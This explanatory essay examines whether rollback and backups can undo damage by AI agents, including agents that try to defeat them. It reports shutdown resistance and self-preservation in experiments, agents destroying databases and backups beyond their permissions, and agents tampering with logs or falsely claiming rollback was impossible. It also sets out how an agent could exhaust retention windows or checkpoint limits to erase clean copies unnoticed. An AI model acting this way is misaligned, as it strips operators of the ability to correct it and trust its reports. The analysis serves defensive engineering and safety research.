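# Whether rollback still works when an AI agent tries to defeat it

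## What rollback is and what it takes for granted

Rollback means returning a computer system, or part of it, to a state recorded earlier. Database engineers have long used it to recover from crashes and operator errors. Operators now also use it to undo damage done by AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as editing files, running commands and calling online services. The need seems common. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 enterprise survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% had lost revenue through agent failures.

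Suppose a laboratory has an AI research agent spend several weeks cleaning a dataset and then running training experiments on it. The agent has access to a repository that holds the laboratory's code, a data store that holds the raw and cleaned data, a job scheduler that assigns experiments to machines, and the logs in which those three systems record what happened. The agent could do damage in any of these places, by mistake or on purpose.

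### Restore points and compensating actions

A restore point is a stored earlier state that the operators can return to. The common types differ in what they hold and what they survive.

A snapshot records the state of a disk, database or machine at one moment. It usually takes seconds to make and is kept on the same storage system. If the laboratory takes a snapshot of the data store every night, it can restore Tuesday's data on Wednesday. If the whole storage system fails, the snapshots are usually lost too. A backup is a separate copy on other storage, such as a weekly copy of the raw dataset with a second cloud provider. It takes longer to make and restore, but it remains available if the original is lost.

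A checkpoint records work in progress so that a program can resume from it. A training run that saves its model every thousand steps loses 400 steps if it crashes at step 9,400. Version control systems such as Git keep the history of a set of files as a series of commits, each recording one set of changes and its author. With version control, the laboratory can undo a single bad edit to the data-cleaning script and keep the good edits that came after it, as long as they do not overlap with the bad one. These terms are used loosely, and in many coding agents a "checkpoint" is a snapshot of the project's files.

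A compensating action is a new action that offsets an effect nobody can reverse, rather than restoring an earlier state. Examples are a refund for a mistaken charge or a new password in place of a leaked one. In a pattern called a saga, database designers divide a long transaction into steps and prepare a compensating action for each one. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with persistent memory, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe attempts to apply sagas to agents. They point out that the method assumes someone has written the compensating actions in advance, and that it fails when an action has had an irreversible external effect.

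*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements that separate exact restoration from compensation. The earlier state must be fully recorded, the party restoring it must already have the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can provide the full record without meeting the other two requirements. Even a small change can be hard to undo completely. In one of the paper's tests on SQLite, a widely used database program, removing a table that an agent had just created left an empty internal table behind.

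### How far a restore reaches

The recovery boundary is the set of things that a given rollback restores. Everything else stays as it is. Wu and colleagues examined 12 agent systems and found three recurring boundaries: the agent's own working state, its project files, and the whole virtual machine it runs on.

LangGraph, a framework for building agents, is an example of the narrowest of these. Each time the agent completes a step, LangGraph saves a checkpoint containing the conversation, intermediate results and pending steps. An operator can resume from an earlier checkpoint, but files the agent has edited since then stay edited. According to the documentation from LangChain, the company behind the framework, replaying from a checkpoint also reruns the later steps, including any requests to outside services. The research agent could therefore submit the same experiment twice.

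Coding agents more often restore the project files. Cline, which works inside a programmer's editor, saves the complete workspace to a separate Git repository after file changes and terminal commands. Other tools cover less. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, rewinding restores edits made with the agent's file-editing tools, but not changes made through shell commands, and usually not edits by subagents (helper agents that do part of the main agent's work). Anthropic advises users to keep using version control as well.

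The widest boundary includes the virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own disk and memory. E2B, a service that rents virtual machines to agents, saves the files, the running programs and the data those programs have loaded. This avoids a mismatch that can occur when a system resets only the files. *DeltaBox* (2026), a paper on fast snapshots for agents, reports that programs still in memory then keep running as though the files had not been reset, so their data no longer matches what is on disk.

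Even this boundary can leave out most of what the research agent touches. If the data store and the job scheduler run on other machines, a perfect restore of the agent's own machine doesn't bring back the deleted records or the used computing time. In Wu and colleagues' formal model, a restore leaves the outside world in its present state. A change or message that has passed outside the recovery boundary, such as an email, a payment or an upload, is called an external effect.

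### The argument for rollback in place of restriction

Agents need wide permissions to be useful. A research agent that can read the data store but not write to it cannot clean a dataset, and one that must ask before each action needs someone available to answer. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an agent on two public benchmarks and counted how often various policies would have stopped to ask for approval. A policy that asked before every action their tool did not rate as harmless or fully restorable would have asked 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 times per run. Those tasks were short. Over several weeks of work the requests would add up, and people who approve hundreds of them may stop reading them.

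An early statement of the idea behind rollback is *GoEX* (2024), a design for a system that runs agents' actions. It proposes that people judge the outcomes of actions after the fact instead of checking each one beforehand, and it relies on the ability to undo an action and on limits to how much damage one action can do. *L3M* (2026) applies the same reasoning inside a working agent system, using undo where it works and restrictions elsewhere. It classes writing to a file as "tame" because the surrounding software saves the old contents first and can put them back. It also classes sending code to a remote repository as "tame", even though nobody can undo it, because a person has approved in advance which repositories the agent may reach.

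The case for giving agents wide permissions is that an agent is more useful the more it is allowed to access and change, and operators can undo whatever it does wrong, so wide permissions have little downside. This argument depends mostly on the claim about undoing, and several writers who favour rollback rely on that claim less heavily. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats permission and reversibility as independent guarantees, one applying before an action and the other after it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) links the two by requiring more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair. Waghmare and Sufi add that a reversible action may still be serious, because harm can reach people before any compensation does.

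Their replay also simulated a rule under which the software saved a private file before the agent added to it, and then no longer asked for approval. Fifteen actions qualified, and rollback restored all 15 files exactly. Fourteen of those actions, however, came from runs in which the benchmark had planted hostile instructions for the agent to find, and only one came from a harmless run. The sample is small, and the replay does not establish that the 14 actions were harmful, but it does show that such a rule can remove approval requests mostly in runs under attack.

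Research offers little evidence on how well rollback works. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found that 27 included any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption, or what resources it took. The count of 27 is approximate. Two people who coded the same sample agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as involving rollback, and the count combines reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing a payment. But these problems are too small to explain the gap between rollback and retrieval, and the survey's searches specifically looked for rollback. Commercial tools have moved faster than the research. By August 2025 the security company Rubrik was selling a "rewind" for agents' changes to files and databases, though one of its managers warned in IT Brew's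 *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that bank transfers and actions outside a customer's control are harder to reverse.

### Six conditions

The claim that operators can undo whatever an agent does wrong holds only if all of the following are true.

1. An intact restore point from before the change exists. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, a blog post of July 2025, recounts how Google's Gemini CLI agent tried to create a folder, failed to notice that the command had not worked, and then destroyed a user's files one by one by moving them into the folder that was not there. The user asked it to revert the operation, and it had nothing to go back to.

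2. The restore covers every place that the agent changed. If the research agent altered the cleaning script and the cleaned data, a Git commit brings back only the script.

3. Someone notices the change in time. The detection delay, which runs from the harmful change to its discovery, has to be shorter than the retention window, which is how far back the kept restore points reach. That window can be short. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints in a session, and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

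4. Undoing the change is affordable. A restore also removes whatever good work came later. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on files that a second person had edited after the agent. Putting back the saved copy recovered the original text every time and wiped out the colleague's edits every time. A merging procedure kept both when the edits lay in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to sort out.

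5. Nothing that has already left the system matters, or the operators can compensate for it. Vanlightly's example is an email to the wrong person, which the recipient cannot unread. Copied data is similar: as *When Agents Act Unwatched* notes, cancelling the action that copied it does not remove the copy.

6. The agent cannot interfere with the undo machinery, meaning the software, storage, credentials and people that make, keep and apply restore points. Some designs give this up on purpose. In Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, the agent itself decides when to go back, selects the restore point and writes the summary of the failed attempt that it carries with it. On a set of 82 long engineering tasks this beat every alternative they tried, including starting again from scratch. It makes good sense for an agent that wants to finish its task, and it would protect nobody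 from one that wanted its changes to stay. Storage that refuses all deletion before a set date is one way to keep restore points out of an agent's hands.

### Accidents and adversaries

The best-known success of rollback after an agent's mistake came in July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. Replit later told IT Brew that the agent had made the claim up. Neither the deletion nor the false claim affected the restore point, Lemkin noticed the deletion at once, and a restore could repair the loss.

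Accidents tend to go this way because the causes of a harmful change usually have little to do with the causes of a failed recovery. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the research agent does serious damage by mistake in one week out of twenty, and that each of the six conditions fails 1% of the time, independently of the damage and of the others. The chance that at least one has failed at any given moment is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%, so damage that nobody can undo occurs in about 0.3% of weeks (0.05 × 0.059). A second, independent backup lowers the risk further, since both copies would have to be bad at the same moment. In real accidents these failures can be linked, for instance when a company keeps its backups on the same disk as the originals, but good engineering can remove many of those links.

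The calculation does not hold for a misaligned agent, meaning one that in a given case acts toward ends its operators do not want. Such an agent can both make a harmful change and cause the recovery to fail, so the two need not coincide by chance. If it has a 60% chance of breaking one condition, the chance of lasting damage is at least 60%, however sound the other five are. The second backup adds almost no protection if the same password deletes both copies. The agent can also combine small weaknesses that would seldom occur together by accident, such as a hard-to-spot change and a slightly short retention window. For the research agent, the weakest point might be a nightly snapshot that its own storage credentials can delete, or a 30-day window in a project whose data nobody checks until the sixth week.

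## Why an agent might work against being rolled back

When a restore fails, the damage often looks the same whatever the agent was trying to do. Suppose the laboratory's research agent has deleted a month of snapshots from the data store. It may have mistaken them for temporary files, which would be an accident. It may have knowingly broken a rule against deleting snapshots to free disk space for an experiment, which would be circumvention in the service of its assigned task. Or it may have deleted them so that nobody could restore the data it had changed, which would be resistance to correction. When a coding agent deleted the software company PocketOS's data, it deleted the backups too, but losing both doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

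### Telling the three apart

An investigator can ask what the agent knew, whether it concealed the act, and whether it would have done the same if rollback had been impossible.

| | What the agent knew | Concealment | Same act with no rollback possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Not that the files were restore points, or not that the command would delete them | None, though its account may be wrong | Yes |
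| Circumvention | That a rule or barrier stood in the way of its task | Sometimes, to protect its score or avoid interruption | Yes |
| Resistance to correction | That operators could undo its changes | Often | No |

Evidence of what an agent knew comes mainly from its logs and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI's flagship model, Astra, is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

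Concealment rules out most accidents, but it is weak evidence that an agent was resisting correction, because the agent may hide a shortcut only to keep its score. OpenAI described such behaviour in its August 2026 technical report on agents that escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs so that an automated grader would not notice they had cheated. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. It is similarly hard to tell whether Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was resisting correction when it worked around a permission and then concealed its edits.

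Operators can sometimes test whether an agent deleted snapshots to free disk space or to prevent a restore. They can rerun the episode many times in a copy of the system, leave the snapshots in place, and tell the agent in half of the runs that nobody can restore from them any more. An agent that is only trying to free disk space should delete unusable snapshots at least as readily as usable ones. If the agent instead deletes usable snapshots in 20 of 100 runs and supposedly unusable ones in only 2 of 100, it was probably trying to prevent a restore. The comparison is less reliable if the agent recognises the rerun as an experiment.

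### The argument that an agent has a reason to resist

The theoretical case that an agent might resist rollback adapts an older argument about shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) traces that argument to Omohundro (2008), Bostrom (2012) and Soares and colleagues (2015). Bostrom argues that certain intermediate aims, including self-preservation, are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

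1. The agent chooses actions by how far it expects them to bring about some outcome, such as a dataset that passes every quality check.
2. Some of the changes it has made help to bring about that outcome.
3. If the operators reverse those changes, the outcome becomes less likely or takes longer.
4. The agent can do something that makes a reversal less likely.
5. Doing so costs the agent less than it expects to lose through a reversal.

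If all five hold, the agent has a reason to protect its changes, even if it has no wish to survive. An agent that has finished its work and is indifferent to being switched off would still do worse, by its own measure, if someone later restored the old data.

Premises 3 to 5 can be written as an inequality. Let V be the value of the outcome to the agent if its changes stay, and W the value if the operators restore the earlier state, including whatever the agent can redo. Let p be the chance of a restore if the agent does nothing, q the chance if it interferes, and c the downside of interfering, including the risk of getting caught. Interfering is worthwhile for the agent when (p − q)(V − W) > c. With invented values of V = 100, W = 60, p = 30% and q = 5%, the left side is 10. If the agent can quickly redo the lost work, so that W is 98, the left side falls to 0.5. If the agent cannot reach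 the undo machinery, q equals p and interfering gains it nothing.

Thornley (2024) proved a related result about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. He assumed, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and does not care for its own sake whether it has tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press. The proof, as Thorstad presents it, does not depend on what the button does, so it should also apply to a button that restores an earlier state.

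Soares and colleagues (2015) called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as the system changes. Most later work, including Thorstad's, concentrates on shutdown, but rollback depends heavily on the last two requirements. A research agent that stops whenever asked but leaves the nightly snapshot job broken for three weeks would pass a shutdown test and still leave the laboratory with nothing to restore.

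Some proposed remedies for shutdown resistance may not prevent resistance to rollback either. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simple grid-based games to have preferences only between histories of the same length, so that they would gain nothing by running longer. But a rollback can remove an agent's changes without shortening its run, and an agent trained this way could still prefer the equally long history in which its changes stay.

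### Objections to the argument

An agent may have several goals, and respect for its operators' wishes could outweigh the value of keeping its changes. Thorstad argues that showing an aim is useful for some goal doesn't show that an agent will probably pursue it, unless we also make assumptions about what else the agent values and how much. Premise 1 of the argument about rollback has the same gap. However, much of his criticism concerns whether agents would resist shutdown while causing an existential catastrophe, and rollback also matters for lesser harms such as a corrupted dataset. He expects few critics to dispute that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations.

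A trained model may also not pursue any outcome consistently, but Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argued that it could still be likely to avoid shutdown. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any reward function (a scoring of situations that the agent tries to maximise) under which the agent performs optimally in the situations it met in training. Swapping two rewards turns any such function that favours shutdown in a new situation into one that disfavours it. If the agent has many alternatives to shutdown, most of the functions disfavour it. Thorstad rejects the equal-likelihood assumption because models carry what they learned into similar cases. That seems right, but resistance then depends on which habits a model carries over, and those could include getting past obstacles.

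The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) gives a reason to expect an agent to cooperate. In this model, the agent wants what its human operator wants but is unsure what that is, so an attempt to stop it is evidence that it has made a mistake. Suppose the agent thinks an edit has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the laboratory and a 20% chance of being worth −20. The expected value is 4 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20) if the agent blocks any restore, but 8 (0.8 × 10) if it lets the operators decide and they restore only when the edit is bad.

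This advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more confident or its operators less accurate. An agent that is 98% sure of its edit expects a value of 9.4 from blocking a restore and 9.8 from deferring to operators who never err. If the operators wrongly undo one good edit in twenty, the expected value of deferring falls to 9.3, so the agent expects to do better by blocking the restore. Rollback can make such errors common, since a broad restore removes good work along with bad. Restores that remove only the harmful change might therefore give a well-meaning agent less reason to interfere.

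### Experiments on shutdown and replacement

Most of the experimental evidence is about shutdown, so it applies only indirectly to rollback. In 2025 the research organisation Palisade gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. A model could allow the shutdown, or interfere with the shutdown script and keep working. In the initial trials, OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs when it was not told to allow the shutdown and in 7 of 100 when it was, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026).

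A fuller version by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) covered thirteen models. As Thorstad summarises it, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction in the user's message to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else cut Grok 4's rate to 2%.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team disputed what these rates measure. Its post *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team counted the model as complying only if it triggered the shutdown immediately, a stricter standard than Palisade's, and found 7% compliance without a warning and 84% with one. When the team told the model that shutdown took precedence over the maths, and that it should comply by asking for the next problem, it complied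 in all 1,000 runs. Compliance stayed at 100% when the message added that a newer model would replace this one. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini. In a test where the shutdown came only after the model had submitted its answers, all three models complied every time.

A one-week replication, BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, found the same pattern in o4-mini, which resisted shutdown in about 15% of runs under Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 runs under DeepMind's. With only 100 runs, the true rate under DeepMind's instructions could still be as high as about 3%.

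These results make a drive to survive an unlikely explanation for most of the behaviour in this setting. They fit premises 1 to 5 rather well, because resistance appeared only when stopping would spoil an assigned task. Commenters on *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* disagreed about how reassuring the fix is. One side held that the problem becomes much easier if operators can state an overriding rule in plain language and have models follow it. The other side answered that operators cannot list every harmful action that would help with a task. That second worry seems justified for rollback, because an operator who writes "allow yourself to be shut down" has given no instruction about deleting old snapshots.

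Tests of replacement are closer to rollback, since an operator puts another version in place of the current one. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* describes tests in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave OpenAI's o1 a strong goal and let it find messages about its coming replacement. In about 2% of tests, o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with the new system. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, models that faced replacement blackmailed a fictional executive, and most still did so when they had no explicit goal and the new model would pursue the same ends. An unfinished task is harder to give as the reason in that case. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that the design made the harmful act the only way to avoid replacement. That review rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive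 and notes that neither of the two studies it assessed tested long-term preventive action. Quietly weakening the operators' backups would be an example of such action.

*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a subtler design by Migliarini and colleagues, in which a model judges a proposed software upgrade twice, once as the current system and once as its possible replacement. The researchers infer a bias if the model invents switching costs when it is the current system and dismisses the same costs when it is the replacement.

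*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) addressed unclear authority by giving each agent a way to check the operator's digital signature. Shutdown requests were inserted into records of unfinished programming work. Seven models received six differently worded requests at ten points in each of 150 tasks and sessions, for 63,000 tests in total. Agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. In a smaller set of Terminal-Bench 2 runs without the signature check, the rate rose from 0% to 23% for Fable 5 and to 47.5% for Qwen. Some apparent resistance may therefore be doubt about who sent the request.

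Agents did not always comply after confirming the sender. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had verified the request. In one test, the model Kimi K3 verified a shutdown request and then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its finished fix. This is close to the motive an agent would have for resisting a rollback.

In the request most like a rollback, agents learned that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not merge the agents' changes. This request produced the least non-compliance in all three settings, and only 0.3% in the developer sessions. That is evidence against the idea that current agents protect their work for its own sake. But cancelling a task also removes the goal that the changes served, so we would expect little resistance from premises 1 to 5 as well. A harder test would be to remove an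 agent's changes while it must still complete the task. Biyani and colleagues also note that their method cannot detect an agent that prevents the request from being sent.

### Persistence and continuation

Developers train agents to keep working when a task is hard, and OpenAI concluded after the Hugging Face incident that this persistence can amplify misalignment. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 cybersecurity tasks the agents were attempting, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. The chance that an agent joined the board or the attack could also rise with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed it. These are correlations, but OpenAI also found a plausible cause in training. When an agent could not finish a task with the tools provided, it sometimes broke through a technical barrier and earned a reward for the result. Such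 probing became more frequent during one training run.

An agent with this habit could defeat a rollback without meaning to prevent correction. Suppose the laboratory restores the old data-cleaning script but still instructs the agent to make every quality check pass. The agent finds its edit missing and makes it again. If the laboratory also restored a permission setting that blocks the edit, the agent may look for a way around it. Operators would need to change the task as well as the files. Instructions also seem to help. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that its production system prompt and surrounding software could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

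Newer models misbehave less on average. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But averages can hide the cases that matter for recovery. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview rates it the company's best-aligned model to date on essentially all available measures, but warns that its rare misaligned actions can be very concerning because it is so capable. Anthropic also reportedly found that the model, when shown earlier turns in which it had undermined safeguards, continued doing so more than twice as often as previous models, though the rate may still be small.

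Continuation matters for rollback because many restore points include the agent's conversation. If the laboratory restores a checkpoint saved after the research agent first worked around a control, the agent resumes with that workaround in its history. To avoid this, the laboratory would have to use a checkpoint from before the first workaround, and it should not start the new run with the agent's own summary of the old one.

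## Deleting or spoiling the restore points

To resume from before an agent's first workaround, a laboratory needs a restore point from that time that still works. The restore point can fail in four ways: someone deletes it, something damages it, it expires, or it already contains the harmful change.

### Four kinds of failure

Deletion is the simplest. The research agent's storage credentials may allow it to remove a nightly snapshot as easily as a temporary file.

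Damage leaves the copy in place but makes it useless. An attacker may encrypt it, a disk fault may corrupt part of it, or the backup system may lose the catalogue that shows which stored pieces belong together. Operators may not find out until they try to restore from the copy, and many do not check it beforehand. In a survey by Veeam (2025), which sells backup software, 98% of organisations had a written plan for responding to ransomware, but only 44% included backup verification in it.

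A restore point expires when the storage system removes it on schedule, usually to save space.

A restore point made after a harmful change contains that change, because backup software copies whatever it finds. Cohesity, a backup company, ran 53 families of ransomware in an isolated laboratory that used its own products, and reported the results in *Ransomware vs. the last line of defense* (2026). With at least twelve of the families, a later backup job finished successfully but stored files that the ransomware had already encrypted. Cohesity considers this the most dangerous outcome, because the operator sees a successful backup. The company sells software that detects such copies, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

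Encrypted files are fairly easy to detect because encryption makes data look random and changes the size of a backup. If the research agent changed 2% of the labels in a dataset from one plausible value to another, the backup would look normal by both measures.

An agent can exploit expiry and contamination without attacking the backup system. The operators have already set up scheduled deletion and nightly copying, so the agent needs only its ordinary permission to edit the data. Immutable storage, which prevents a record from being deleted before a set date, doesn't solve this. It keeps a copy of the corrupted dataset as reliably as a copy of the clean one, and it stops protecting the clean copy when that date arrives.

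### How long a clean copy lasts

Expiry and contamination together set a deadline for noticing a change. Each night after the change, the system adds a snapshot that contains it and removes an old one that doesn't, until no clean snapshots are left.

Let R be the retention window, s the interval between snapshots, and D the detection delay. When the agent makes its change, the latest clean snapshot is between 0 and s old. The system deletes that snapshot at age R, so the detection deadline falls between R − s and R after the change is made. A clean restore point is certain to remain if D is less than R − s, and none remains if D is more than R. Between those limits, the outcome depends on how long before the change the system took its last snapshot.

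If the laboratory takes daily snapshots and keeps each for 30 days, it can count on having a clean copy if it notices the change within 29 days. If it takes weekly snapshots instead, it can count on having one only if it notices within 23 days.

Suppose the research agent corrupts the labels on day 0 and someone notices on day 45. The oldest snapshot dates from day 15, so every snapshot contains the bad labels, even if all the backup jobs worked and nobody touched the storage. If someone had noticed on day 20, the laboratory would still have had about ten clean snapshots.

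If a researcher spots odd results on day 27 and the team spends a week tracing them to the labels, the last clean snapshot expires during the investigation. The laboratory should therefore suspend scheduled deletion as soon as anyone suspects a problem.

It can also extend the window with little extra storage by keeping a few older snapshots. Taking one snapshot every 30 days and keeping each for a year guarantees a clean copy for 335 days after a harmful change. But the latest clean copy may be a month older than the change, so restoring it could also lose that month's good work.

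Evidence from computer intrusions suggests that 30 days is often too short. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations that Google's security consultancy Mandiant carried out in 2025. The median time before anyone discovered an intruder was 14 days, so in more than half of the cases a 30-day history would have held a copy from before the break-in. For espionage the median was 122 days, so in at least half of those cases even a 90-day history would not have gone back far enough.

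Some intruders who used a hidden-access program called BRICKSTORM went undiscovered for nearly 400 days. Kutscher notes that organisations commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so they can't see how such an intrusion began. An organisation that doesn't know when the intrusion started can't tell which of its older backups are clean.

### Histories limited by count

Some tools keep a fixed number of restore points instead of keeping each one for a fixed time. The Hermes agent, for example, keeps up to 20 per project. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, Hermes saves a checkpoint before it edits files or runs certain destructive commands, if the user has turned the feature on.

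The busier the agent is, the less time those 20 checkpoints cover. A sample list in the documentation shows three checkpoints of one project in three consecutive minutes. At that pace, 20 checkpoints cover about 20 minutes, compared with 20 hours at one checkpoint an hour.

If a system keeps only the 20 most recent checkpoints, the one from just before a harmful edit disappears once the agent has created 20 more. An agent could therefore remove the last clean copy by doing a lot of ordinary work, and a monitor that looks for deletion commands wouldn't detect this. A busy agent with no bad intentions would have the same effect. Under a 30-day limit, working faster wouldn't make a clean snapshot expire sooner.

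Hermes partly protects against this by creating at most one checkpoint per directory in each turn of the conversation, and none if nothing has changed, so the agent can't use up the list within a single long turn. But all projects share 500 MB of storage by default, and when that fills up, Hermes drops the oldest checkpoint from each project in turn, always leaving at least one. Heavy work in one project can therefore remove checkpoints from another. Hermes also deletes the checkpoints of any project that nobody has worked on for more than seven days.

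A tool could avoid most of this by keeping one checkpoint per day for a fixed period, as well as the latest 20. The recent checkpoints would help with mistakes the user notices at once, and the daily ones would follow the same timing rule as ordinary snapshots.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

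In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. It ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token for Railway in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says he did not know it also allowed deleting production data. The agent deleted the production volume with one request, which Crane says took nine seconds. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

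Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. He spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people were arriving to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

Reports conflict on whether those three months of data were recovered. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026) describes them as permanently lost, but later statements from both companies contradict this. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post of 27 April in which Crane wrote that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*,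 stated that the customer was back "with all their data". PocketOS therefore got its data back about three days after the deletion, but the claim that the recovery was complete comes from Railway, which has an interest in making it.

Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used to restore the data. He says that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the agent's request made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. If the data came from the off-site copies, the case is a good argument for keeping copies that a customer's credentials can't delete. If it came from ordinary backups that Railway had hidden but not yet erased, PocketOS was mostly lucky.

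The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the right choice was not obvious when creating a token. In either account, one token had authority over both the data and the backups.

Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, and the company has since extended that delay to requests like the agent's and to the backups themselves. This would have been enough for PocketOS, which noticed the deletion almost at once, but a deletion on a Friday evening would become final on Sunday evening, before many companies are back at work.

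Requiring approval before a deletion takes effect can give better protection. Railway customer danniel-porto (May 2026) reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's own agent had erased a database while trying to repair it. The customer had no backup. Railway's support bot replied that, judging from the customer's screenshots, the deletion was marked "Discarded" and had never taken effect.

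By the test in the previous section, the loss of PocketOS's backups looks like an accident. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. An explanation written afterward is weak evidence of its cause, but the circumstances support this one. Destroying the backups did not help the agent complete its task, and Crane describes no attempt to hide the deletion. However, the agent used a token meant for another purpose, despite a rule against unrequested destructive commands, and that is closer to circumvention.

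The incident shows that an agent can destroy a company's backups without knowing where they are, or even that they exist, if one credential controls both the data and the backups. It is not evidence of intent.

### What ransomware operators do to backups

Ransomware attacks provide better evidence about deliberate attempts to destroy backups. Ransomware operators encrypt a victim's data and demand money for the key. A victim who can restore from backups has less reason to pay, so the operators have a strong motive to destroy the backups. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the full report behind Kutscher's summary, reports that ransomware operators systematically targeted backup systems in 2025. Attackers also deleted the backups of South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service in June 2024, according to a security consultant quoted by ITWeb.

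For Sophos' *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes* (2024), the research agency Vanson Bourne surveyed 2,974 IT and security professionals in early 2024 whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. TechRadar's *Ransomware attackers are increasingly targeting backups* reports that 94% said the attackers had also targeted their backups. The lowest figure for any sector was 82%, in distribution and transport. Sophos found that 57% of the attempts succeeded, so attackers compromised the backups of roughly 54% of the victims surveyed (0.94 × 0.57).

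Victims whose backups were compromised paid the ransom in 67% of cases, against 36% for victims with intact backups, according to TechNewsWorld. SC Media's *Compromised backups send ransomware recovery costs soaring* gives their median recovery cost as $3 million, against $375,000 for victims with intact backups. Only 26% fully recovered within a week, against 46% of the other group. Losing backups may not explain the whole difference, because an organisation with weak security is more likely both to lose its backups and to recover slowly. Sophos sells security products, and survey respondents may have missed some attempts or misjudged others.

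Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), also conducted by Vanson Bourne, included 1,214 organisations whose data attackers had encrypted. Of these, 66% used backups to recover data, up from 54% a year earlier, and 48% paid the ransom. Only 2% recovered no data. Respondents could give more than one answer, so at least 14% both used backups and paid.

However, getting some data back is a low standard. In Veeam's *Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* (2026), only 28% of organisations whose data had been affected by ransomware recovered all of it. On average, they recovered 72% of the affected data, according to ITPro's *Security leaders overconfident about ransomware recovery*. Veeam benefits commercially if customers worry about their backups, but it has also published less worrying figures. According to a report from Coveware, its incident response business, the share of ransomware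 cases resolved by payment fell from 77% to 20% over six years. The 20% is well below the 48% in Sophos' survey, probably because Sophos' figure covers only victims whose data the attackers had encrypted.

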